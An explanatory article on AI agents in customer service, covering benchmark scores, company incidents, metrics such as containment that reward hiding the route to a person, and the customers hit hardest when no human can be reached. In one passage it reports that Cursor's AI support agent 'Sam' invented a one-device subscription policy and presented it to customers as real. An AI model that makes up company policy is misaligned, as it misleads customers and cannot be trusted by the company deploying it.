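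Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a stricter test from Microsoft called ThinkingBox, which grades the records an agent leaves behind and checks whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. On the same assumptions, the agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts would pass about 12% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent, however. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also succeeds 90% of the time on average, but its pass^8 is 90%, compared with 43% if its failures were independent.

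Companies would prefer this second agent because they can predict what it will do, but customers might not. If the first agent fails, the customer can try again with a 90% chance of success, provided that the first attempt did no damage. The second agent will fail every time on the tenth kind of problem, so only someone outside the system can help a customer who has it. Consistent failure is therefore a stronger argument for access to a person than random failure.

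### Scores that went out of date within months

Early results from these tests still circulate, and most of them are now far too low.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Original written tasks | Under 50% (GPT-4o, 2024) | About 85% (the best models of late 2025) |
| Written banking tasks | About 25% (GPT-5.2, at launch) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Phone calls | 30.4% (GPT Realtime, August 2025) | 79.9% (Phonic 1) |

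The first row is only a rough comparison, because Sierra had added phone-company tasks and corrected others before the later score. The 2024 models were also inconsistent. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks.

The latest banking scores come from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The leading agent failed almost half the tasks, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored just below it, at 50.7% and 50.5%. Some of the newest models may not be listed yet, so the best available agent could be better. When Sierra launched the banking test, it also tried giving the agent exactly the documents it needed, and the best score rose only to about 40%. This suggests that agents had trouble applying the policy as well as finding it.

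Voice agents have improved fastest. In August 2025, even the best would usually have failed a caller with anything complicated to arrange. More recently, on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Live-1 Astra scored 74.5% in a single trial, and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%. But the test covers only English, and its accents come from synthetic voices.

These scores compare AI agents with one another, not with people. A human agent who had to find the right rule among 698 documents would make mistakes too. The tests show that AI agents are improving quickly and that even good ones still fail many complicated requests, but they can't show whether an AI agent that scores 51% is better or worse than the person who would otherwise have answered.

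### Four companies that had to backtrack

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and asked for the difference back. An employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still refused the refund.

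In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada's chatbot was probably a scripted one with a wrong answer in it, although people often cite this case as an example of a language model making things up. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt also reached a person who recognised the mistake, but this didn't lead to a refund. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling, and by February 2024 the chatbot was no longer on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

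In April 2025, a bug logged out users of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, when they switched between computers. One of them emailed support and got a reply signed "Sam", which was an AI agent based on a language model. The reply said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The agent had made up the policy, and some customers announced online that they were cancelling before the company noticed.

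Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, apologised publicly and said the company had refunded the user. Cursor kept AI as the first stage of its email support but began labelling the AI's replies. A label would have made customers more suspicious of the wrong answer without correcting it.

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, reduced repeat inquiries by 25% and took less than two minutes per case, down from eleven. These are the company's own figures and don't come from a randomised comparison. The assistant presumably handled the easier cases, so comparing its results with those of human agents has the selection problem described above.

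In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that the company would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna had estimated that its assistant did the work of 700 agents, and outside contractors employed many of its human agents. Many retellings mistake this estimate for a count of dismissals and say that Klarna sacked 700 people and then regretted it. One example is Chum (2026), headlined *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, Polish for "Klarna dismissed 700 workers".

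Klarna still uses its AI assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents. According to Chum's August 2026 account, Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. The company now appears to use AI for most contacts and people for the difficult ones, which is a smaller retreat from AI than the headlines suggest.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the workers keep them.

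The bank has continued to automate and is extending an AI agent that connects customers to the right kind of support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* reports that the bank also made new job cuts in 2026, but these were among technology staff.

These stories are weak evidence about how often AI agents fail, because a human agent who misstates a fare rule to one caller doesn't make the news. The Air Canada and Cursor cases show that a company may not notice a wrong automated answer until customers complain, and that the same wrong answer can go to everyone who asks. At Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, managers wrongly forecast how much human work would remain. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that other employers have also found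 that human judgement still matters in many roles.

### A person with an AI helper

Companies can also have a person answer customers while an AI suggests replies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied this arrangement using data from 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was built on an early GPT model, and agents could use or ignore its suggestions during text chats.

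With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, which would explain why the best had little to gain. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which a typical agent seldom sees but which appeared often enough in the assistant's training data.

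Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant, and they asked for a manager less often. *The source list*, a website that summarises research on AI, gives that drop as 25%, alongside figures from the study's working-paper version. So how often customers ask for someone else depends partly on how well the first person helps them, and an AI can improve that help without replacing anyone.

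The study covers one firm and technology that is now several generations old. More recent evidence is broadly consistent with its findings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment on AI assistance for Alibaba's human workers, also found signs that the tool can disrupt the work of top performers. Another randomised field experiment, *Engaging customers with AI in online chats* (2026), found faster replies and happier customers in some chats, according to Wang and colleagues, but poor results when the company had already failed the customer once.

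Some of the savings come from more routine improvements. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the company's advisers used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now type a request to an AI tool. The 64% is the fall in the time it takes to handle a case and doesn't measure how many more problems the advisers solve.

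This arrangement blurs the choice between a bot and a person, because a customer who insists on a human agent may reach one who is sending a language model's suggested replies. Those suggestions probably help when a new agent faces an unusual technical problem. They are less helpful when the customer asked for a person because the AI's answer was wrong.

### What is left for people

AI agents will probably keep taking over problems with one right answer that they can work out from the company's records and rules. The τ-bench tests measure how well agents solve these problems, and scores are rising quickly. Agents will probably also mishear names on the phone less often, since that is a technical fault.

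Better models will probably help less when a record is wrong or incomplete. If the courier's system shows that a parcel arrived and the customer says it didn't, reading the company's documents more skilfully won't settle the matter. Someone has to investigate or decide whether to believe the customer. An AI agent could do some of this if the company let it contact the courier and accept a customer's word for claims up to a set amount. How much of this work stays with people therefore depends partly on what companies are willing to let an AI agent decide.

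A bereaved customer who missed a deadline by a day may deserve a refund even if the policy doesn't entitle them to one. The τ-bench scores don't measure how well AI agents handle such exceptions, because the tests count a departure from the policy as an error.

Automated systems also make mistakes of their own. Cursor's customers couldn't have discovered the truth by asking Sam again, because Sam was the source of the false policy. A second AI agent might be able to check the first one's work, but if both rely on the same faulty document, they will probably give the same wrong answer. Correcting such a mistake takes someone who has a reason to doubt the answer and can compare it with what the company really does.

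Angry customers are a less clear case, because Alibaba's human workers did so badly with those who were already frustrated. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, did better. As AI agents take over routine work, human agents will spend more of their day on conversations that have already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an AI and take over its failures may burn out and gradually lose the knowledge of customers' problems that made them useful.

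## Why do customers get stuck before they reach a person?

Customers can get stuck for ordinary reasons, such as a chatbot misreading a sentence or a queue that closed at five. Companies don't always fix these faults quickly, partly because a customer who gives up takes no more staff time and never collects a refund. It's much easier to show that companies have this incentive than that any particular company acted on it.

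### Where the way to a person breaks down

In 2026, hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. The company's automated assistant identified itself as generative AI, said it couldn't process her request, and offered to connect her to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer word for word. It made the offer four times but never connected her. Pollick wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. She spent two weeks chasing her $125, according to Christopher Elliott (2026) in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*. She got it back after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted PayPal, which then phoned her and apologised.

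PayPal's assistant correctly treated the case as one that needed a person and offered a transfer. The failure came later, somewhere between the assistant and PayPal's staff, so a better language model might not have helped.

Other customers get stuck earlier because the system doesn't recognize their request. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American financial regulator, warns that a chatbot may start the process for a disputed payment only if the customer uses particular words. In a 2020 complaint to the CFPB, a person described receiving a collection notice for a debt they didn't owe. They had no account, but the phone menu kept asking for account details and the online chat kept telling them to log in. Neither system had an option for people who weren't customers.

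A transfer can also set the customer back even when it goes through. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, distinguish a cold transfer, which moves the customer to the next stage with no explanation, from a warm one, in which the first agent stays to explain the case. Customers they surveyed preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. Chatbots have typically made cold transfers, so the customer has to start again. An AI agent can write a summary for the next person, which should make this problem easier to fix than it was with scripted chatbots.

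Losing the record of a case can be worse than making the customer repeat it. A bank customer told the CFPB in January 2023 about three chats over roughly a week. In the first, the bank promised to open a dispute and give a provisional credit within 48 hours. In the second, it admitted that it had never opened the dispute, then repeated the promise without giving a case number. By the third, the bank still had no dispute on file. The CFPB uses this complaint to show the limits of chatbots, but the customer wrote of "agents", some of whom may have been people.

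Some transfers reach no one because staff work shifts, while a bot can answer all night. One of Elliott's readers said that getting through the prompts could take ten minutes, and that the call then nearly always went to voicemail. In another complaint to the CFPB, from October 2022, a customer had spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a credit report. The company's automated line confirmed that the report was unfrozen, but the mortgage lender still couldn't open it, and the customer's refinancing had stalled.

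Finally, there may be no way to ask for a person. A complaint from February 2022 describes a chat window stuck on its typing screen and phone numbers that led only to automated systems. Sometimes the company has no staff to answer. BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities and colleges, told Dada and colleagues in 2022 that at least one client had chosen a chatbot and no live agents.

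The CFPB calls the repetitive kind of failure a "doom loop", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the phrase "chatbot purgatory" in April 2026. Neither estimated how often it happens. Complaints show what can go wrong, but they come from people annoyed enough to write to a regulator. The CFPB quotes only a handful, while an estimated 98 million Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The complaints also date from 2020 to early 2023, when most bank chatbots were scripted. Pollick's case is only one account, from someone campaigning for a right to reach a human, but it does show that customers can still get stuck in a loop when the chatbot uses generative AI.

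### How hiding the exit improves the figures

Suppose a company's bot receives 100,000 contacts in a month. It solves 60,000 of them and passes 25,000 to human agents. In the other 15,000, the customer gives up. The company reports a containment rate of 75%, because 75,000 contacts ended without a human agent, but the bot's resolution rate is 60%.

Now suppose the manager in charge earns a bonus for containment and moves the "speak to a person" button two menus deeper. Ten thousand customers who would have found it no longer do. Of these, 2,000 keep trying and get an answer from the bot, while 8,000 give up. If human agents solve 90% of the problems they receive, the month looks like this:

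| | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 60,000 | 62,000 |
| Passed to a human agent | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Gave up | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| Containment rate | 75% | 85% |
| Bot's resolution rate | 60% | 62% |
| Solved by bot or human | 82,500 | 75,500 |

The manager's containment rate rises by ten points, but 7,000 more customers are left with an unsolved problem. Basing the bonus on the bot's resolution rate wouldn't help, because that rises too. The overall share of problems solved, whether by the bot or by a person, falls, but to measure it the company would have to find out what happened to the customers who left.

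A company can end up hiding the button for reaching a person without anyone planning it. Companies often test two versions of a page on different customers and keep the one that scores better. If the score is containment, the share of conversations that end without a human agent, the version with the hidden button wins, and the people running the test may never ask why it scored better.

Customers who keep trying can raise the containment rate further. Someone who gives up three times and reaches a person on the fourth attempt counts as three contained contacts and one transfer. That is a containment rate of 75%, even though the bot never helped them.

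### When hassle saves the company money

Containment saves staff time, but a company can also save on refunds. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models how this can happen without a chatbot.

The model is a game between a company and its dissatisfied customers. Some customers have serious claims, some have minor ones and some are making theirs up. The first agent they reach can offer only limited compensation. To get more, a customer has to escalate the claim to a manager, which is slow and irritating. Dukes and Zhu call this the hassle cost. Customers go on only if they expect the extra money to be worth the hassle, and the company knows this when it decides how much the first agent may pay out. An earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), added the condition that the company honours legitimate complaints.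 So the company in the model saves money on the claims that customers drop, without cheating anyone who persists.

Suppose that, of 1,000 dissatisfied customers, 600 deserve $20 and 400 deserve $100. If the first agent can pay in full, the company pays out $52,000. Now suppose the first agent can offer only $10, and getting the rest takes an hour of calls that customers would pay $30 to avoid. Customers who deserve $20 would gain only another $10 by going on, so they take the $10 and stop, while those who deserve $100 would gain another $90, so they go on. The company now pays $46,000, saving $6,000. Customers lose that $6,000, and the 400 who persist also bear $12,000 worth of hassle. If customers would pay only $5 to avoid the calls, everyone would go on and the company would save nothing. This matches Dukes's finding that restricting the first agent is profitable only when customers' hassle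 costs are high enough.

Hassle can also deter false claims. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about the research, gives the example of a shop that makes customers bring in a defective laptop before it will refund them. This works because a liar has no defective laptop to bring. But an hour on hold takes just as long for honest callers as for dishonest ones. It screens out impatient callers, and a determined fraudster may be more patient than a busy customer with a real complaint.

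Dukes and Zhu (2020), in *Why Bad Customer Service Won't Improve Anytime Soon*, argue that chatbots increasingly serve as the first agent a customer reaches. A bot suits this role because the company no longer has to pay someone to say no. They add that some systems estimate a caller's anger from the tone and pace of their voice, and transfer callers who seem likely to take their business elsewhere. They don't say how many companies do this.

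The evidence behind the model comes from interviews at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. Most had at least two levels of agent. One Indian call centre, which served a seller of language courses, forbade its first-level agents to give refunds. Customers who insisted had to phone the American headquarters during business hours. The interviews show that such arrangements exist, and the model proves that they can increase a company's profit, but it doesn't show how many companies chose them for that reason. Companies also have an ordinary reason for using levels, which is to save expensive specialists for difficult requests.

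Competition can correct the problem when customers are free to leave and the company wants them back. In a University of Minnesota summary of the research, Zhu explains that companies that depend on long-term customers give the first agents customers reach more freedom to compensate them. These companies probably also charge more to cover the cost of this better service.

This correction is weak where customers can't judge the service before they buy. The CFPB points out that people discover how a bank handles problems only after they have joined it, when leaving is a nuisance. Borrowers often don't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments, and nobody chooses a credit reporting company. The correction is also weak in a market with only a few sellers. When one of them moves its phone service to chatbots to save on labour, the others have a reason to follow, according to Financial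 History (2024), a magazine that interviewed Dukes. If they do, annoyed customers have no better seller to switch to.

Behavioural economists use a broader term, sludge, for effort or delay that makes it harder for people to get what they are owed, whether or not it is deliberate. The hour of calls in the example and PayPal's broken transfer are both sludge. Dukes and Zhu's model helps explain why a company might leave sludge in place even when removing it would be cheap. The broader term is useful to regulators because they can count steps and minutes without having to prove a motive.

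*Why is customer service so bad?* reports that Americans spend an average of 13 hours a year in phone queues. But Dukes and Zhu's 2020 article gives 13 hours as the time Americans spent in 2013 disputing purchases or resolving problems with customer service, which could include much more than waiting.

### Telling intent from neglect

Bad design and too few staff could cause nearly everything described so far. *How to get better customer service, and skip the rage* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017) reported on a long-running American survey of customer anger, which found that call centres were understaffed despite companies' good intentions. Calls also arrive at random, so even a well-run centre will sometimes have a queue, as *Why is customer service so bad?* concedes.

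A company can neglect its chatbot for financial reasons without wanting customers to suffer. The CFPB suggests that a bank may have its engineers focus on promoting financial products through the chatbot and leave too little money for making it reliable. One customer's banking app asked which account the question was about, then asked again, and never got any further. That looks like a bug, and Pollick's loop does too, since the assistant had told her it was still in beta testing.

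Internal documents are the best evidence of why customers get stuck, and they are available in one case. According to Slashdot's *HP Deliberately Adds 15 Minutes Waiting Time For Telephone Support Calls* (2025), the computer maker HP imposed a 15-minute minimum wait on support calls in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and Italy from 18 February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *HP intentionally made customers hold for 15 minutes for telephone customer service* quotes the recording, which apologised for "longer waiting times". HP played this message regardless of how many people were calling. The technology news site The Register obtained the internal memo, and PC Gamer quotes its aim to "influence customers to increase their adoption of digital self-solve", meaning online support. HP soon cancelled the policy after customers and its own staff objected.

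At least one large company, HP, made callers wait on purpose and misled them about the reason. The memo's stated aim was to move people to online support, which has nothing to do with refunds. The case is therefore good evidence that companies will add delay to raise containment, but much weaker evidence for the motive in Dukes and Zhu's model.

Without a memo showing the company's intent, an investigator would have to look at patterns in waits and obstacles. If understaffing is the cause, waits should rise and fall with the number of callers. If the company is saving on payouts, the obstacles should be worst for requests that cost it money, such as refunds, and mild for customers who want to buy something. If Dukes's version of the model is right, first-level agents should also have more authority over expensive products than over cheap ones. A regulator could test some of this by having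 people phone the same company with different requests. Even a large difference in how those callers are treated wouldn't prove that the company planned it, because a company naturally hires more people for the phone line that brings in revenue.

How a company responds to a known fault may reveal more than how the fault began. The transfer button in the worked example could have ended up in the wrong menu by accident. But if the manager then sees that 23,000 customers a month are giving up and chooses to leave it there because containment is at 85%, the fault is now deliberate.

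### Why people avoid a machine that might pass them on

Customers learn to get around these obstacles. Another of Elliott's readers types "representative" into the box, several times if necessary, and usually gets through. Experiments suggest that much of this avoidance of bots is gatekeeper aversion, which has more to do with being passed on to someone else than with dealing with a machine, though companies may see it as prejudice against bots.

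*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) surveyed 400 people about a recent service contact. More than three quarters of those who used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a live agent. But chatbots solved only 34–42% of problems, while live agents solved 79–87%. These figures rely on people's recollections. They also probably include many scripted chatbots, so today's AI agents may well do better.

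The main experiment turned this trade-off into a game with real waiting. Participants chose between queuing for a live agent, who always succeeded, and starting at once with a bot, which might fail and send them to a queue for the agent. They knew the bot's chance of success. Each participant made 33 choices, then had to sit through the resulting waits for three of them before collecting a fixed payment. The analysis covers 597 people.

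Suppose the bot, the queue and the agent each take 20 seconds. Going straight to the agent then takes 40 seconds. Starting with the bot takes 20 seconds if it works and 60 if it fails, which averages 40 if the bot succeeds half the time and 30 if it succeeds three times in four. In the second case, anyone who cared only about average time would choose the bot. But where the bot was faster on average, the share of participants choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time alone would predict.

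Kagan and colleagues then tested the reasons separately. In one version they removed the labels and the chance, so participants chose between a one-stage and a two-stage process with fixed times. If only time mattered, people would pick the two-stage process in 5.5 of every 11 choices, but they picked it about 4.5 times with short waits and 4.3 times with long ones. So people dislike a transfer even when they know how long it will take. Adding chance made them even less willing to choose it.

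The word "chatbot" had a limited effect on people's choices. When a bot and a person offered the same two-stage process with the same chance of success, 51 of 100 people chose the bot. In the main experiment, naming the bot made no clear difference when waits were short but put people off when the waits doubled. This effect is milder than in the experiments where the label alone made people rate identical service lower. Kagan and colleagues' participants knew how well each option worked, so they had less reason to guess from the label. The effect grew in a more realistic version of the experiment, where research assistants played the live agent in a real chat and the share choosing the bot fell by seven percentage points.

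Avoiding the bot can also be sensible. If the bot succeeds 40% of the time, as in the survey, starting with it in the example above would take 44 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for going straight to the agent. A long queue for the agent would make starting with the bot faster again, but customers usually can't see how long the queue is.

Telling customers how long each option takes may make them more willing to try the bot. When Kagan and colleagues displayed the average total time for each option, up to 20 percentage points more people chose the bot in the long-wait version, but there was no significant difference when waits were short. Five to ten points more people chose a bot that told them when it had no solution than chose one that always suggested something, right or wrong, but only when waits were short.

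The April 2026 version of California's bill would have required companies to estimate the wait for a human agent. Kagan and colleagues also showed their participants the total time for the bot. Customers might leave the bot if the estimated wait for a person were two minutes, but they would probably stay with it if the estimate were forty.

A third remedy is to give customers whose bot has failed a shorter wait for a person than those who went straight to the queue. Kagan and colleagues didn't test this as a separate treatment, but they estimated its effect from participants' choices. By their estimate, making waits 10% shorter for people who had tried the bot would save more in staff costs than either kind of information.

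Participants waited only about a minute and had no real problem to solve, so the effects may differ in size for a customer with an empty bank account. Whenever the bot failed in the experiment, a person then fixed the problem, which doesn't always happen in real life. A customer who has been through a loop like Pollick's has reason to doubt that the bot will lead to a person at all. Companies that make it hard to reach a person probably teach their customers to ask for one before trying the bot.

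## Who loses most when no person can be reached, and who gains from automation?

Customers who type easily, have time to spare and know the trick can reach a person by typing "representative" until the chatbot transfers them. Customers who are old, ill, hard to understand on the phone or in the middle of a crisis lose most when that is the only way to reach one. Some of them also gain from automation, because phone calls and human agents were already failing them. The evidence is strongest for older people and people who stammer. For emergencies, it consists mostly of individual stories.

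### How unevenly the burden falls

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, calls customers vulnerable if their circumstances make them especially likely to come to harm. It counts four causes: poor health, a bad life event such as a bereavement, little financial cushion, and low capability, which includes weak digital skills. The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,500 adults and interviews with 20, all conducted in spring 2024. The first row below comes from a separate, larger survey reported in the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025).

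| Dealing with financial companies | Vulnerable | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Felt there were suitable ways to make contact | 61% | 72% |
| Had a slow response to an enquiry | 16% | 11% |
| Failed to get information they needed | 15% | 13% |
| Couldn't do something with a product, such as extend a loan | 11% | 6% |

Most of these gaps are modest, and most vulnerable customers got what they wanted. But a smaller group did much worse. Among people who faced poor health, a bad life event and having little money to fall back on all at once, 32% had failed to get information they needed.

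The FCA found that at least 51% of adults with all four causes of vulnerability had found customer service on the phone difficult and confusing because of a health condition, compared with 3% of adults with none. The comparison is partly circular, because everyone in the first group has poor health by definition and nobody in the second does. The difficulty still matters, because the phone is often the only alternative to a website. The figures cover calls answered by people as well as by machines, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty automation causes.

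### Requests that don't fit the menu

Greg, a 76-year-old in the FCA's interviews, phoned his pension provider to ask how much his payments would rise. He struggles with the internet, so the phone was his only option. He gave up after about ten minutes of menus he found hard to understand. He still didn't know the answer when the researchers spoke to him.

Callers using a spoken menu have to remember several options while judging whether a later one might fit better. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, note that working memory and processing speed tend to decline with age. Older people usually keep a wide general vocabulary, but menus and scripted chatbots tend to use technical words, which older people learned late, if at all. Conditions such as mild cognitive impairment make all of this harder.

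Sharifi and colleagues collected 57 requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. One woman wanted to watch her "wolf utubes" with the phone held sideways, but the picture had stopped turning. A person can guess what she means, but a keyword search for "screen rotation" would miss her request because she didn't use that term. The most common flaw, in 24 of the requests, was missing information, such as which device or app was involved.

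The researchers then tried 48 of these requests on a search engine. The original wording led to a correct solution 35% of the time. When GPT-4o asked follow-up questions and rewrote each request, the figure rose to 69%. The answers to its questions came from the older people's real conversations with helpers, so the gain came partly from asking for missing facts and partly from better wording. A phone menu can't do either, but an AI agent can do both if the company has built it to ask questions before it answers.

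People had trouble with the original requests too. Younger adults said they understood 66% of them and 94% of the rewritten ones, although they saw only rewrites that experts had judged correct. An AI agent that clarifies an older customer's request before passing it to a human agent could therefore help the customer more than either agent would alone.

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents that operate a smartphone for its owner. The agents were tested on 249 tasks that 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, described in their own words. Every agent completed fewer than half of them. Many requests, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," described a problem without saying what to do about it. Rewriting 100 of the requests as plain instructions raised one agent's successes from 37 to 61 and another's from 23 to 46.

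The result may partly show that these agents were bad at ordinary speech from anyone. Rewriting also helped with requests that the researchers had already classed as clear, and no younger people took part for comparison, so the study doesn't prove that AI agents fail older people in particular. The agents also weren't customer service systems.

### When a pause sounds like the end of a sentence

Someone who stammers may "block", meaning no sound comes out for several seconds. A voice system that waits a fixed time for an answer treats the silence as the end of the sentence, or as no answer. It then cuts in and asks again.

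In September 2025 the British charity STAMMA surveyed 356 people who stammer about their last call to a business. According to STAMMA's *UK Businesses Failing in Their Duty to People Who Stammer* (2025), 24% got stuck on a voice recognition system. One of them repeated a 14-digit tracking number about ten times to an automated menu. The frustration made the stammer worse, and the caller was in tears by the end of the call.

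Recent speech recognition systems still make enough errors for that story to be plausible. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested eleven openly available systems on recorded interviews with people who stammer. Measured against the words each speaker intended, the best had an error rate of about 14% and the worst about 73%. If a system had a 14% chance of getting each digit wrong, independently of the others, it would get a whole 14-digit number right about one time in eight. A system limited to digits should do better, though its accuracy may fall if the caller grows more anxious with each attempt. The simplest remedy is to let callers type the number on the keypad.

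Human agents also failed many of these callers, so reaching a person would not have been enough for them. In STAMMA's survey, 32% had their words guessed, 31% were talked over and 14% had the agent hang up on them. These percentages may be higher than they would be among all people who stammer, because a charity's survey probably attracts people with bad experiences. Some agents may not have realised that the caller had a stammer. In a YouGov poll that the charity commissioned in 2024, only 36% of call centre workers realised that silence on the line could come from a caller stuck on a word.

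Some people avoid voice systems altogether. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stammer. About 42% didn't use voice-based AI tools at all. Companies that look only at calls to their voice line will miss these customers.

Deaf people who speak face a related problem, because voice assistants often can't understand their accents. The effect of automation on blind customers is less predictable. Bridget, another of the FCA's interviewees, said that financial companies' staff often asked her to read out reference numbers she couldn't see, and never remembered that she was blind, but she had no trouble with her phone company's voice recognition system.

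### Emergencies

Fraud victims need someone to act before more money leaves the account. They may also fail the usual security checks, since a thief who takes over an account can change the password and the phone number. In the FCA's interviews, Don said that staff at his local branch were very helpful after a scam, but that his bank's telephone service hadn't helped when he needed it most. His account and Amy Pollick's two weeks of chasing PayPal are anecdotes that don't show how often this happens. Automation could also help fraud victims. A machine that freezes a card at once is more useful than a fraud specialist at the end of a long queue, and NatWest's AI agent sorted problem payments more accurately than the phone menu it was meant to improve on.

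When a customer dies, someone else has to contact the company, and a bot that begins by asking callers to log in gives a widow no way to close her husband's account. The FCA looked at how seven banks and building societies handled bereavements and powers of attorney, which let one person manage another's affairs. It found staff who followed standard steps rigidly with acutely distressed callers, and one case in which a bank told a customer to prove their identity at a branch they couldn't get to. Some firms did better by giving every bereavement to a specialist team. The review gives examples but no count, and staff rather than bots were responsible for most of the failures it describes.

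Tenants facing eviction have a deadline, so a correct answer that arrives the day after a court hearing is too late to help them. Delay is therefore unusually harmful to them, whether a bot or a queue causes it. This is an inference from the deadline, and we can't use it to estimate how many tenants lose a home because they couldn't reach anyone.

### "I'm elderly, not an idiot"

The best-known protest by customers who felt shut out began when Carlos San Juan, a retired urologist, had trouble with a cash machine in Valencia. The bank's staff "flatly refused to come out and help", according to the Taipei Times (2022). They wouldn't let him in because he had no appointment. He told AGE Platform Europe, a network that campaigns for older people, that he had gone home without money for several days and that the bank had referred him to an app.

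San Juan wrote a manifesto titled "I'm elderly, not an idiot". About 100 friends and acquaintances signed it in December 2021, and he then put it on the petition site Change.org. He asked for "human attention" at the bank, and NDTV quotes him as saying that staff had made him feel "humiliated" when he asked for help. AP's *Spanish Retiree Fights Digital Bank Divide, Seeks Human Help* (2022) reported that on 8 February 2022, aged 78, he handed the government a petition with more than 610,000 signatures. By the start of March it had nearly 650,000.

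The economy minister, Nadia Calviño, stood beside him and promised "effective measures" by the end of the month. On 21 February the banks signed an updated version of their agreement on social commitments. AEB (2022), the Spanish banking association, lists longer counter hours, priority for older customers in branches and on the phone, and simpler cash machines, apps and websites. The counters were to open from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., according to The Nomad Today's *Spanish banks committed to expanding face-to-face service for elderly*. In a reply published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the government told parliament that the plan guaranteed in-person and phone service at no extra cost.

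At the signing of a Spanish banking protocol for the financial inclusion of older people, the governor of the Bank of Spain said that digitalisation had clear benefits and that governments were determined to speed it up (Hernández de Cos, 2022, *Firma del Protocolo bancario para la inclusión financiera de los mayores*). The banks had agreed to soften the change for older customers, and nobody was proposing to reverse it.

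San Juan's branch had staff, but customers could see them only by appointment, so his complaint was about the bank's rules as much as its machines. People signed his petition on a website, which suggests that many were sympathisers who could manage online banking themselves. The signatures therefore show how widely Spaniards shared his anger, but not how many were shut out.

Nearly four years later, Spain's parliament returned to the subject with a general law on customer service. The preamble to *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), published in Spain's official gazette (BOE), says that older people, people on lower incomes and residents of smaller municipalities have weaker digital skills on average, and are therefore the most at risk of losing access to financial services. It adds that a substantial number of municipalities have no bank branch, but gives no figures for any of these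 claims. A right to reach a human by phone does little to make up for a missing branch, because customers can't deposit cash by phone.

The banks' 2022 plan gave priority to older customers. The preamble to the 2025 law says instead that any customer who wants personal attention should be able to get it, and that financial companies should also consider a customer's age, disability and digital skills.

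### Who is better off with the machine

Text chat helps many deaf customers because, unlike a phone call, it doesn't require them to hear or speak. This benefit comes from the text, since a human agent who types would serve them just as well. Automation helps indirectly by making text chat cheap enough to offer at all hours.

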